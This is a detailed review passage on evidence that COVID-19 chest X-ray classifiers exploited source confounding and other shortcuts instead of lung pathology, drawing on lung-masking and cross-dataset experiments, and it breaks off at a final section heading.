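# Evidence that COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers did not rely on lung pathology

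## What were these classifiers, and what would show that they read the lungs?

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a flat image of the chest in which air appears black and denser tissue appears white. During 2020 and 2021, many research groups trained neural networks to classify these images as COVID-19 or not COVID-19. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19* lists accuracies between 71.9% and 99.92% for these networks. Other researchers soon asked whether the networks had learned to recognise disease in the lungs or had learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

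### COVID-19 on a radiograph

Healthy lungs look black on an X-ray because they are full of air, with fine white lines where the blood vessels run. In COVID-19 pneumonia, fluid and inflammatory material fill some of the air spaces, and those regions turn paler. The most common finding is ground-glass opacity, which Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, describe as a hazy grey where the lung should be black. Where fluid has completely replaced the air, the X-ray shows a whiter patch called consolidation. Both signs tend to appear in both lungs, near the outer edges and the bases. Influenza and other viral infections can produce much the same picture, according to López-Cabrera, Orozco-Morales and colleagues (2021) in *Current limitations to identify covid-19 using artificial intelligence with chest x-ray imaging*.

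For that reason the label "COVID-19" usually comes from RT-PCR, a laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material in a sample from the nose or throat. The test is sometimes wrong, but it can distinguish one virus from another and does not depend on anyone's reading of the image. Because the label describes the patient rather than the radiograph, a classifier may be trained on images labeled "COVID-19" that show no sign of disease.

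Patients with COVID-19 often have normal chest imaging. *Clinical, radiological and therapeutic characteristics of patients with COVID-19 in Saudi Arabia* reports normal imaging on admission in about half of all patients, including 60% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, though the severe group had only 16 patients. In *Chest X-ray findings monitoring COVID-19 disease course and severity*, 130 of 350 patients who had tested positive had a normal first radiograph, and 48 of them later developed visible abnormalities. Ippolito, Pecorelli and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic impact of bedside chest X-ray features of 2019 novel coronavirus*, found that a radiologist identified 37% of infected patients in the first five days of symptoms and 76% after that.

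So a classifier that relied on visible lung disease should miss a fair number of infected people, at least in an ordinary emergency department.

### The scores, and what they measure

Accuracy is the share of all images that a classifier labels correctly. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of positive images that it labels positive, and specificity is the share of negative images that it labels negative. Precision is the share of images labelled positive that are in fact positive. Most classifiers produce a score, so all four figures depend on the cut-off the user chooses. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

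Two networks from the first months of the pandemic became standard references. Ozturk, Talo and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Detection of COVID-19 Cases Using Deep Neural Networks with X-ray Images*, presented DarkCovidNet, which distinguished COVID-19 images from images with no findings with 98.08% accuracy. When they added pneumonia as a third class, accuracy fell to 87.02%. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, reported 93.3% accuracy over three classes (normal, other infection, COVID-19), with a precision of 98.9% for COVID-19.

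López-Cabrera and colleagues compare these with radiologists' sensitivity of 57 to 65%. The lower figure comes from a study by Ippolito and colleagues, in which one experienced radiologist read the X-rays of 518 patients with suspected infection. The upper figure comes from a study by Castiglioni and colleagues, though its published version gives 64% for each of two radiologists.

Comparing 98% with 57% overstates the gap, though, because the first is an accuracy and the second a sensitivity. DarkCovidNet's test had four healthy images for every positive one, so a program that called every image healthy would have been about 80% accurate. DarkCovidNet's sensitivity for COVID-19 was 90.65%. The radiologists' range is also on the low side of the evidence. Cochrane's *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?* pooled 17 studies of chest radiographs and found a sensitivity of 73.1%,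 with individual studies ranging from 44% to 94%.

| Reader | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (Ippolito and colleagues) | 518 suspected patients | 57% | 89% |
| Pooled studies (Cochrane) | 8,529 suspected patients | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| Two radiologists (Castiglioni and colleagues) | 110 suspected patients | 64% and 64% | 78% and 86% |
| Network (Castiglioni and colleagues) | the same 110 patients | 80% | 81% |
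| DarkCovidNet (Ozturk and colleagues) | public collections, COVID-19 or no findings | 90.65% | 99.61% |

Human readers can find more cases if they accept more false alarms, but DarkCovidNet, in the last row, found nine in ten with hardly any. This may be partly because its task was easier. The radiologists had to distinguish COVID-19 from other conditions that bring breathless people to hospital, while DarkCovidNet's negatives in this test were radiographs with no findings.

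Ozturk and colleagues offered another explanation, that a well-trained network can pick up details too faint for the human eye. That is possible, and the network of Castiglioni and colleagues found more cases than the two radiologists did on the same images. But a large advantage should appear regularly when networks and radiologists read the same radiographs, and mostly the advantage is small. The review *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* gives 82% accuracy for the network DeepCOVID-XR and 81% for a consensus of radiologists. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, the AUCs were 0.68 for the software and 0.67 for the radiologists. These comparisons don't prove that the networks with the highest scores used shortcuts, but they make those scores surprising enough to need an explanation.

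### How a network learns the task

Nearly all of these classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a texture. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, and the last layers turn the result into a score for each class. Training adjusts the network's numbers, often millions of them, to reduce its errors on labelled examples.

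A few hundred COVID-19 images are very few for training a network, so many groups started with one that had already learned to sort ImageNet, a collection of more than a million ordinary photographs. They then continued the training on radiographs, a step called fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained COVID-Net this way. Castiglioni and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, shrank each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and adapted the last two layers to classify images as COVID-19 or not.

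Their radiologists did not outline the lungs or mark diseased areas. The network received whole images and labels. Such a procedure does not favour lung tissue over a letter in the corner of the film, because the network can use any pattern that lowers its error on the training images.

### Source confounding

Researchers usually check a trained network with an internal test, which uses held-out images from the same sources as the training images. An external test uses images from sources absent from training. Ozturk and colleagues ran an internal test called five-fold cross-validation, in which the network trains on four fifths of the images and is tested on the remaining fifth, and the process is repeated five times with a different fifth held out each time. Castiglioni and colleagues also ran an internal test, on 110 patients from a later week at one of the two hospitals that had supplied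 the training images.

Internal tests may not reveal that a classifier has learned to recognize an image's source instead of disease. Suppose a team takes 100 positive radiographs from archive A and 100 negative ones from archive B, and the archives differ in some trivial way, perhaps in contrast or in the lettering on the films. The team trains a network on 80 images from each archive and holds back the other 20 from each. If the network has learned only that images from A are positive, it classifies all 40 held-back images correctly, for an internal accuracy of 100%. The team then tests it at a new hospital on 100 infected and 100 uninfected patients, whose images all happen to look like those from A. The network labels all 200 positive, so accuracy and precision are both 50%. Sensitivity is still 100%, which can mislead when reported alone. If only 20 of the 200 patients were infected,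 accuracy would be 10%.

This match between label and image origin is called source confounding. More cross-validation does not reveal it, because every fold contains the same match. The University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School, uses the phrase "worst-case confounding" in its account of a 2021 audit by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee. In that account, Janizek explains that techniques for correcting a partial association between disease and source do not work when the association is perfect.

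DarkCovidNet fits the worked example closely. Its 125 positives came from one public collection, and its 500 images without findings and 500 pneumonia images came from another. In the pooled results for the three-class version, the network confused pneumonia with no findings in 122 of the roughly 1,000 images from the second collection, but classified only two as COVID-19. This is only a hint that it distinguished the collections more easily than the medical categories within one, because a rare class attracts fewer false alarms anyway. COVID-Net's training data were more mixed, since one source supplied both COVID-19 and other pneumonia images, but every normal image came from a collection that contributed no COVID-19 images.

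Seven collections recur in the experiments that followed:

- **The Cohen collection** is a public repository of COVID-19 images that Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues opened in 2020, and the most common source of positives.
- **COVIDx** is the composite of five public collections behind COVID-Net, with 13,975 images, 358 of them COVID-19.
- **QaTa-COV19** is a compilation by researchers at Qatar University and Tampere University in Finland.
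- **BIMCV** is the medical image bank of the Valencia region in Spain, with COVID-19 images from 11 hospitals.
- **NIH ChestX-ray** is a pre-pandemic collection from the US National Institutes of Health, with 108,948 images in its first release.
- **CheXpert** holds 224,316 pre-pandemic radiographs from Stanford Hospital in California.
- **The paediatric Kaggle set** holds 5,863 radiographs of children, from a pneumonia competition on the data-science site Kaggle.

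### What each kind of evidence can show

A classifier that relies on lung disease should do well on severe cases, worse on mild ones, and fail where the lungs look normal. At least one network behaved this way. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, cite a Spanish group whose network was 97% accurate on severe cases, 88% on moderate ones and 66% on mild ones, and could not learn to detect patients without symptoms. Few of the public collections record severity, so most investigators had to look for less direct signs.

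Lung masking means blacking out the lungs, either along their outline or with a box that covers them. If a network trained on the masked images can still sort them, the dataset contains clues outside the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni found this with a network trained to identify each image's source collection. Such a result does not show whether a network trained on complete images uses those clues, the lungs, or both.

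An external test runs the finished classifier on X-rays from another hospital. Its accuracy should hold if it learned signs of lung disease and fall if it learned to recognize which archive an image came from. In the Washington audit, accuracy fell by half. Accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as milder cases or different equipment at the new hospital, and the size of the drop does not identify the feature that failed.

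To find that feature, researchers used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Bright spots on a laterality marker, the letter or token that shows the patient's left or right side, are hard to reconcile with a diagnosis. Bright spots on the lungs don't establish that the network detected disease, because the map doesn't show what it responded to there. Wang and colleagues published maps of several COVID-19 patients in which the highlighted areas lay mainly in the lungs, and concluded that COVID-Net was not relying on improper information. The sample was small, and even a correct map would not have ruled out a response to a difference in contrast or sharpness across the whole image, including the lungs.

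Counterfactual images come closer to an experiment. The investigator alters a radiograph so that the classifier should give the opposite answer, often using a second network trained to make negative images look positive, and then examines what changed. Added haze at the lung bases is evidence that the classifier relies on lung pathology, while added lettering at the edge of the film is evidence that it relies on a shortcut. But a generating network tends to change many things at once, so finding out which change affected the score requires altering one feature and leaving the rest of the image alone.

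## Can a network still classify radiographs when the lungs are removed?

In 2020, Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each radiograph and trained a network to identify which dataset the image came from. In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* (2021), Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues blacked out the lungs and trained networks to recognise COVID-19 itself. The networks did well on both tasks. The second result applies directly to COVID-19 classifiers, while the first requires a further inference.

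### Naming the collection from the edges

Maguolo and Nanni used four of the collections listed above: NIH ChestX-ray, CheXpert, the paediatric Kaggle set, and the Cohen collection, which supplied the COVID-19 images. They resized every image so that its shortest side measured 360 pixels, then placed a black square over the centre. They tried squares with sides of 240, 270 and 300 pixels, which hide 44%, 56% and 69% of a square image. The largest leaves a border 30 pixels wide. Many radiographs are not quite square, so a smaller share of them is hidden. For example, the largest square hides 57% of an image measuring 360 by 440 pixels.

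They then trained AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN from 2012, to name each masked image's source. The AUCs ran from 0.92 to 0.999.

The network assigned 88 of 144 Cohen images (61%) to the correct collection, although the AUCs were above 0.9. The AUC depends only on how the network ranks images, whereas it identifies a Cohen image correctly only if it gives "Cohen" the highest of four scores. Cohen's was by far the smallest of the four collections, and choosing a rare class in doubtful cases does little to improve a network's performance in training. The network can therefore rank Cohen images well and still assign many of them to a larger collection.

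Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* that covering the lungs with a central square of fixed size leaves some lung visible. The visible parts are likely to be the outer edges and the bases, where COVID-19 tends to show. This matters less when a network is telling pre-pandemic collections apart, because those images contain no signs of COVID-19.

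Maguolo and Nanni noted that the square also hides any marks of origin in the middle of the picture, such as differences in contrast or processing. They therefore treated their results as a minimum, because a network given the whole image should recognise its source at least as easily.

### From the source to the diagnosis

AlexNet did not predict COVID-19 in this experiment, but the result is relevant to COVID-19 classifiers because of source confounding. When all the positive images come from the Cohen collection and all the negatives come from elsewhere, a network that can recognise a Cohen image from the edges of the film can score well on COVID-19 without using any information from the lungs.

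The argument is sound for datasets built that way, and it shows that a high score is possible without lung pathology. It applies less well to COVIDx, because Wang and colleagues also took some images of other pneumonias from the Cohen collection. Recognising a Cohen image in COVIDx therefore narrows down the diagnosis but does not determine it.

A COVID-19 detector that found 61% of positives would be much less sensitive than DarkCovidNet, which found 90.65%. Lowering the cut-off would have caught more of the Cohen images and, with AUCs of 0.92 or better, need not have added many false alarms. But the 88 images alone don't account for the sensitivities that other groups published.

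Maguolo and Nanni's experiment is evidence about the datasets, but later writers have sometimes treated its results on identifying an image's source as results on diagnosis. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) presents the experiment as a finding about identifying COVID-19 infection, with similar results whether or not the lungs were present, which would make it direct evidence about COVID-19 classifiers. Maguolo and Nanni's own summary is easy to read this way because it mentions obtaining similar results from images without most of the lungs.

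The same paper suggests that a network might use ECG leads, the wires that monitor a patient's heartbeat, instead of the lungs. It estimates that 30% of COVID-19 images show them. The leads run across the chest and can extend beyond a mask over the lungs. They are a sign of hospital care, and a healthy person having a routine X-ray would not normally have them.

### Leaving one collection out

Maguolo and Nanni also ran a test in which recognising familiar sources should not help. They trained a network to separate Cohen images from the other collections, but kept one of those collections out of training and used it for the negative test images. A network that had learned the signs of COVID-19 should still rank Cohen images above these unfamiliar negatives. The AUCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.68.

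An AUC of 0.68 is weak, but 0.36 is stranger because it is worse than guessing. The network gave the negative image a higher COVID-19 score than the positive one in 64% of pairs.

That can happen when a network learns a rule that holds for its training collections and reverses on a new one. Suppose Cohen images have fairly bright borders and the two training collections of negatives have dark ones. The network learns that a brighter border means COVID-19. If the left-out collection of negatives has even brighter borders, the same rule gives its images higher COVID-19 scores than the real positives get.

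Maguolo and Nanni found some support for this kind of explanation inside the network. They took the values in its last hidden layer, which represent each image as a long list of numbers, and used a technique called t-SNE to plot the images on a flat map with similar ones close together. The left-out collection sat far from the other non-COVID collections. This suggests that the network had learned to classify images as "not COVID-19" when they resembled the negatives in its training data, which the new negatives did not.

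This also makes the test hard to use as a measure of how well a classifier detects lung disease. A left-out collection may differ from the rest in so many ways that even a network that had learned some signs of disease would do badly. The paediatric Kaggle set, for instance, contains only children's radiographs. Maguolo and Nanni thought leaving a collection out could be a fairer protocol in principle, but warned that it might be very hard to carry out with the data then available.

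### Hiding the lungs from COVID-19 classifiers

Sadre and colleagues used the diagnosis as the label, so they did not need an argument about sources. Their networks had to sort images from the fifth version of COVIDx into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They called their procedure "ROI Hide-and-Seek", the region of interest (ROI) being the lungs.

To find the lungs they trained a U-Net, a type of network that labels every pixel of an image, on 2,400 radiographs with the lungs already marked. Its output let them prepare five versions of the dataset:

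- **Whole images** kept everything.
- **Lungs isolated** kept only the pixels inside the lung outlines.
- **Lungs removed** blacked out those pixels and kept the rest.
- **Lungs framed** kept only what fell inside rectangular boxes around the lungs.
- **Lungs boxed out** blacked out the boxes and kept the rest.

They then trained five networks separately on each version and tested each one on images altered in the same way. Two were later releases of COVID-Net, CXR3-A and CXR4-A. The other three were AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-50, all pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The training scripts for the two COVID-Nets cut off the top 8% of each image, where hospitals often print text, so text there cannot explain those two networks' results.

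| Network | Whole images | Lungs isolated | Lungs framed | Lungs removed | Lungs boxed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net CXR3-A | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
| COVID-Net CXR4-A | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.863 |
| AlexNet | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.910 | 0.873 | 0.817 |
| VGG-11 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.920 | 0.927 | 0.897 |

Accuracy barely changed when the lungs were removed along their outlines. ResNet-50 fell from 0.933 to 0.927, and CXR4-A did not change. Removing the lungs in boxes lowered accuracy more, but ResNet-50 still reached 0.897. AlexNet fell the most, from 0.917 to 0.817.

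Each network was trained anew on the masked images, so these figures measure how well the rest of the image predicts the label, not what a network relies on when given the whole radiograph. Still, they show that a network could exceed 80% accuracy on this dataset without access to the lungs.

Sadre and colleagues also remarked that both COVID-Nets did better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs. That is true of the outline versions, where ResNet-50 showed the same pattern but AlexNet and VGG-11 did not. With boxes, all five networks did better on the part containing the lungs. The gaps in the outline comparison are also only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to support a strong conclusion in a test of this size.

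### How many images the accuracies rest on

Sadre and colleagues list 1,579 test images: 885 normal, 594 with other pneumonia and 100 with COVID-19. Their results don't fit those numbers.

The published accuracies do not match the listed test set, in which most images are normal. ResNet-50, given whole images, correctly identified 95% of normal images, 93% of pneumonia images and 92% of COVID-19 images. On the listed test set, those rates would give an overall accuracy of 0.941, but the published figure is 0.933, the plain average of the three. For the other networks and versions, the accuracy also equals the average of the three sensitivities, as one would expect if each class had the same number of test images.

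The precision figures make it unlikely that Sadre and colleagues had simply averaged the classes. If there were 100 images per class, ResNet-50 got 95 normal images right, and its precision of 0.905 for that class implies that it labelled 105 images normal. The same calculation gives 101 images labelled as pneumonia and 94 as COVID-19, for a total of exactly 300. With the listed class sizes, it gives about 1,623 labels for 1,579 images, which is impossible.

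The smaller test set probably came from the original COVID-Net project. On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe a test set with 100 COVID-19 images and say they used it for both the CXR3 and CXR4 models. COVID-Net's published accuracy of 93.3% is the plain average of its three sensitivities (95%, 94% and 91%), as it would be if the three classes were the same size, and its precision figures are consistent with a total of 300 labels.

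Of 300 images, ResNet-50 classified 280 correctly with the lungs visible, 278 with the lungs removed and 269 with them boxed out. Removing the lungs therefore lowered its total by only two images, which is less than one percentage point. Boxing out the lungs lowered AlexNet's total from 275 to 245.

With 300 images, an accuracy of about 93% has a margin of roughly three points either way from the random choice of patients alone. Small differences between columns or networks therefore mean little, and Sadre and colleagues report only one figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training runs. The general finding doesn't depend on these differences, because the lowest accuracy without lungs was 81.7%, while guessing among three equally common classes would give 33.3%.

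### Which mistakes the networks made

The results show a pattern by class that is not visible in the overall accuracies. The next table gives the number of correct answers per 100 images for each class, first with whole images and then with the lungs boxed out.

| Network | Normal | Other pneumonia | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net CXR3-A | 95 → 84 | 91 → 82 | 87 → 88 |
| COVID-Net CXR4-A | 96 → 84 | 89 → 83 | 89 → 92 |
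| AlexNet | 95 → 84 | 89 → 76 | 91 → 85 |
| VGG-11 | 94 → 89 | 92 → 88 | 93 → 91 |
| ResNet-50 | 95 → 94 | 93 → 86 | 92 → 89 |

Across the five networks, boxing out the lungs reduced the number of correct classifications by 86, of which 40 were normal images, 39 were other pneumonia and only 7 were COVID-19. Both COVID-Nets correctly identified slightly more COVID-19 cases when the lungs were boxed out.

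A network can maintain its sensitivity by labeling more images as COVID-19, and the training may have encouraged this, since Sadre and colleagues counted errors on COVID-19 images four times as heavily as errors on other images. But the precision figures imply only a modest rise in false alarms. Wrong COVID-19 labels rose from 17 to 38 among the 1,000 answers that the five networks gave for images without COVID-19. Confusions between normal images and other pneumonia rose more, from 54 to 112, and make up about two thirds of the additional errors.

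Removing the lungs most impaired the distinction between normal and pneumonia images, and the sources of the images may explain why. According to Wang and colleagues, all the normal images in COVIDx came from a pneumonia-detection challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which had drawn on the NIH collection. The same challenge supplied most of the pneumonia images, so knowing an image's source helps little in separating the two classes. No COVID-19 image came from the challenge, so a network that recognised the challenge's images could rule out COVID-19 without looking at the lungs.

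Other explanations are possible. Patients with COVID-19 may have been sicker than the rest, and so more likely to be X-rayed lying down or attached to equipment, which would show outside the lungs even if every image came from one hospital. "Other pneumonia" is also a broad category that may be harder to recognise in general. All the counts come from the same 300 radiographs, so similar mistakes by the five networks are not independent evidence.

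### Outline masks and box masks

Every network classified fewer images correctly when the lungs were boxed out than when they were removed along their outlines. The difference ranged from 5 images for VGG-11 to 17 for CXR3-A and AlexNet.

An outline mask leaves a lung-shaped hole that still shows how large the lungs were, how high the diaphragm sat and where the heart pressed against them. Disease can affect that shape. It can also affect the mask, because a U-Net finds lungs partly by the contrast between dark air and pale tissue and may misplace the border where fluid has turned the lung pale. The shape of the hole can therefore still indicate disease. Sadre and colleagues added the box version to avoid this problem, mentioning both leftover lung borders and lung shape.

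In the study's own measurements, the U-Net found 96.8% of the lung pixels in test images from the NIH collection and 91.9% in images from the Cohen collection. An outline mask would thus leave about 3% of the lung area visible in NIH images and 8% in Cohen images. The visible lung could show actual disease. It could also indicate which collection an image came from, since ragged masks would be more common in the Cohen collection, which supplied many of the positives.

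A box removes the slivers and the silhouette, but it also covers much of the heart, the spine and the space between the lungs, together with any wires or tubes that lie over them. Hiding those may account for some of the extra loss of accuracy, so the gap between 0.927 and 0.897 for ResNet-50 should not be attributed entirely to information leaking through the outline. A box fitted to each patient also still reveals the height and width of the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni's square was the same size in every image, which avoided that problem but left some lung in view.

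Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues were concerned that their outline masks would introduce a bias, because segmentation might fail more often in patients with pneumonia. They repeated their experiment with rectangular masks large enough to cover the lungs completely and found no significant difference. They ran this check on PadChest, a pre-pandemic Spanish collection, with pneumonia as the label. The result suggests that lung shape was not an important clue there, though it doesn't rule out such a clue in COVIDx.

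Neither mask removes every legitimate sign of illness. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, give the example of pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall, which may remain visible outside a lung outline. An outline mask also leaves most of an enlarged heart in view, although a box covers it. Good performance without the lungs may therefore be legitimate for such conditions, but it is harder to justify for COVID-19, whose usual signs on a radiograph are in the lungs.

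### The same test on other collections

COVIDx might have been an unusually bad dataset. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues ran a more gradual version of the experiment on three pre-pandemic collections, using VGG16, a 16-layer relative of VGG-11, to separate pneumonia from control images. They masked a growing share of the lungs and trained the network on the masked images at each step. If all the useful information were in the lungs, the AUC should have fallen towards 0.5 as more of the lungs was masked.

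With the lungs completely hidden, the AUC was still well above the 0.5 expected from chance: almost 0.88 on PadChest, 0.79 on the RSNA images and about 0.74 on CheXpert. PadChest and CheXpert each come from a single hospital, so mixing archives cannot explain the results on those two datasets. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues suggest that a hospital may examine patients it already suspects of having the disease in a different department or on different equipment. The network could then learn to recognise the machine.

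Sourget and colleagues also used PadChest to test how much of a classifier's performance simple facts about the patient might explain. They trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer CNN, on images with the lungs boxed out, and its AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74. A basic statistical model using only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body reached 0.60. Those three facts help predict pneumonia, but the area around the lungs contained more information.

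Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues built a COVID-19 dataset of a kind that had become common in 2020, with 424 positive images from the Cohen collection and 4,878 controls from CheXpert. Hiding the lungs had little effect on the result. *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the Hide-and-Seek protocol on QaTa-COV19, in which no institution supplied both positive and negative images. The average AUC was 0.998 both with whole images and with the lungs boxed out.

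## What happens when positive and negative images come from the same hospitals?

If source confounding explains the high scores on images without lungs, those scores should fall sharply when the same hospitals supply both classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying the Hide-and-Seek masks to both QaTa-COV19 and a second dataset, BIMCV.

### One network, two datasets

Their version of QaTa-COV19 had 3,761 positive images from five public collections and 3,761 negative images from seven others. Their BIMCV dataset had 2,461 positive and 2,461 negative images, all from the Valencia region's image bank. They resized every image to 512 by 512 pixels and retrained all the weights of a VGG-16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, separately on each version of each dataset. The table gives the averages from five-fold cross-validation, with accuracy at the cut-off that maximized the sum of sensitivity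 and specificity.

| Dataset | Input | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QaTa-COV19 | Whole images | 0.998 | above 99% |
| QaTa-COV19 | Lungs boxed out | 0.998 | above 99% |
| BIMCV | Whole images | 0.734 | 68% |
| BIMCV | Lungs boxed out | 0.525 | 55% |

The last AUC has a margin of 0.075 either way, so on BIMCV images without lungs the network did no better than guessing.

QaTa-COV19 was probably so easy to classify without the lungs because its negatives came from other collections. Neither dataset is enough to show this alone. The network might have scored 0.998 on QaTa-COV19 by picking up real signs of illness outside the lungs, and the boxes might have hidden too much of the BIMCV images for VGG-16 to learn anything from the rest. But the same boxes left enough of the QaTa-COV19 images for a nearly perfect score. QaTa-COV19 also includes the BIMCV positives, so if something outside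 the lungs marked those patients as having COVID-19, it should have helped the network tell them from other patients in the same hospitals, and it did not.

The two datasets differ in more than their hospitals. Most of the QaTa-COV19 negatives come from pre-pandemic collections, and one of the seven sources is a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets* criticises COVID-19 studies that compared elderly patients with children. A child's smaller frame is obvious even with the lungs covered, so part of the 0.998 may reflect age, which would also be a shortcut, rather than a hospital's equipment or lettering. QaTa-COV19 is also about 50% larger than BIMCV, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between chance and near-perfect performance.

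### Testing each network on the other dataset

Zhang and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on whole images from one dataset and tested it on the other. The network trained on QaTa-COV19 had an AUC of 0.50 on BIMCV, and it labelled every negative image positive. The network trained on BIMCV had an AUC of 0.84 on QaTa-COV19. (One passage in their article reverses the two directions, but the figure captions and the cross-validation results agree on this reading.)

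The failure on BIMCV resembles the earlier example with archives A and B. In QaTa-COV19, every image from the Valencian bank's pandemic-era collections was positive, so a network could learn to label anything resembling them positive. The negatives included PadChest images from a hospital in the same region, but those predate the pandemic and may look different. In the BIMCV test, both positives and negatives come from the bank's pandemic-era collections, so the same rule would not separate them. Zhang and colleagues' saliency maps support this explanation.

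An AUC of 0.50 means that the scores did not separate infected from uninfected patients, so no choice of cut-off would have prevented the failure.

The 0.84 is harder to interpret because it is higher than the 0.734 that the same kind of network scored on BIMCV itself. QaTa-COV19 may be an easier test, with more obvious differences between its sick and healthy patients. The shared positives may also have inflated the score, since Zhang and colleagues do not mention removing them before this test, and a network tends to give high scores to positive images it saw in training. The overlap can't explain why the network trained on QaTa-COV19 scored only 0.50 on BIMCV, because it should have raised that score too.

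### Changing only the negatives

A cleaner experiment would keep the positives and change only the source of the negatives. Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020) had come close to this early in the pandemic, in *Unveiling COVID-19 from Chest X-ray with deep learning*. They collected 447 radiographs from a hospital in Turin, 297 positive and 150 negative, all from patients who had a swab test because of fever or respiratory symptoms. They cut each image down to the lungs and trained ResNet-50 on these images.

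Networks trained and tested only on Turin images had an AUC of 0.65 or 0.67, depending on which collection was used for pretraining. Networks trained with added negatives from the Guangzhou hospital had an AUC of 0.97 on a test that included such negatives, but 0.64 or 0.65 on the Turin images alone.

Adding negatives from Guangzhou thus raised the score by about 0.3 without making the networks any better at telling infected from uninfected patients in Turin. One network correctly identified 95% of the negatives in the mixed test but only 33% of the negatives from Turin. The gain did not carry over to negatives from another source. The networks trained with Guangzhou images scored 0.57 and 0.63 on a test that mixed Turin images with RSNA ones.

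The Turin test had only 90 positive and 45 negative images, so an AUC of 0.65 could easily be off by 0.1. An error of that size is still much smaller than the gap between 0.65 and 0.97.

### How much is left to find

An AUC of 0.65 or 0.73 is poor for a diagnostic test, but this is partly because of the images. *BIMCV COVID-19+* (de la Iglesia Vayá, Saborit and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Valencian bank gathered its first positives. The bank included every chest image taken between 26 February and 18 April 2020 of anyone who had a positive swab or antibody test in that period. Some of the images date from as much as 50 days before the nearest test, and no network could find lung disease in an image taken before the patient fell ill. In the radiologists' reports on 2,429 imaging studies, the label "COVID-19" occurs 802 times and "normal" 284 times.

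*A comparison of Covid-19 early detection between convolutional neural networks and radiologists* (Albiol and colleagues, 2022) reported better results with the same image bank. The study included adults from the bank's 23 hospitals whose first X-ray was taken within a week of a test. The negatives were patients tested over the same months who never had a positive result. Four CNNs combined reached an AUC of 0.856 on images from the patients' first visits. On a subset of those images, the combined network scored 0.85 and the consensus of five radiologists scored 0.71. The study had 11,739 training images, more than twice as many as Zhang and colleagues' entire BIMCV dataset, which may account for some of the improvement.

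They also trained one of the four, DenseNet-121, on COVIDx, where it found 89% of COVID-19 cases with a precision of 98%. On the Valencian images, the same type of network found 76% of cases at a specificity of 78%. Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole gap, because these first-visit images were probably harder to classify, since early disease is fainter.

It is unclear why the combined network outperformed the radiologists. It may have detected faint lung changes that they missed. Albiol and colleagues did not isolate the lungs, however, and they acknowledge that the network may also have used other features, such as signs of male sex or obesity. Portable X-ray machines, which are a common worry because staff use them for very sick patients, are an unlikely explanation because they produced similar shares of the positive and negative test images (22% and 25%).

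### Shortcuts within a hospital

BIMCV is a regional image bank, though Zhang and colleagues call it a single facility. Its first release drew on 11 hospitals, and de la Iglesia Vayá and colleagues list 20 scanner models, a few of them for CT. A dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives overall may still have unequal numbers at each hospital or on each machine. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) reports that, among the bank's positives, signs of COVID-19 were more common under some imaging protocols than others. A network could therefore learn to recognize the protocol instead of the disease.

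This problem can arise even within one hospital if its COVID-19 ward has its own X-ray machine, as *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the AUC was 0.525 with the lungs boxed out, so such cues were of little use outside the lungs. But a machine's characteristic contrast would also affect the lungs, and boxing them out does not test for that.

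One remedy is to score each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital doesn't help the classifier. *AI-Assisted Diagnosis for Covid-19 CXR Screening* (Barbano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2024) did this with an enlarged version of the Turin dataset covering four Italian hospitals. The share of positives differed sharply between hospitals. San Luigi, near Turin, supplied 250 positives and 477 negatives, while a heart centre in Milan supplied 156 positives and no negatives. Balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) averaged 0.78 across the four hospitals. It rose to 0.80 when the team added a training penalty that pushed the network to represent patients with the same diagnosis similarly, whichever hospital they came from.

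The Milan figure, 0.87 before the penalty, is weak evidence of an ability to tell positive patients from negative ones, because the Milan data had no negatives. San Luigi's 0.83 is better evidence. At the Turin hospital that Tartaglione and colleagues had studied, the figure was only 0.68.

### One hospital, one machine

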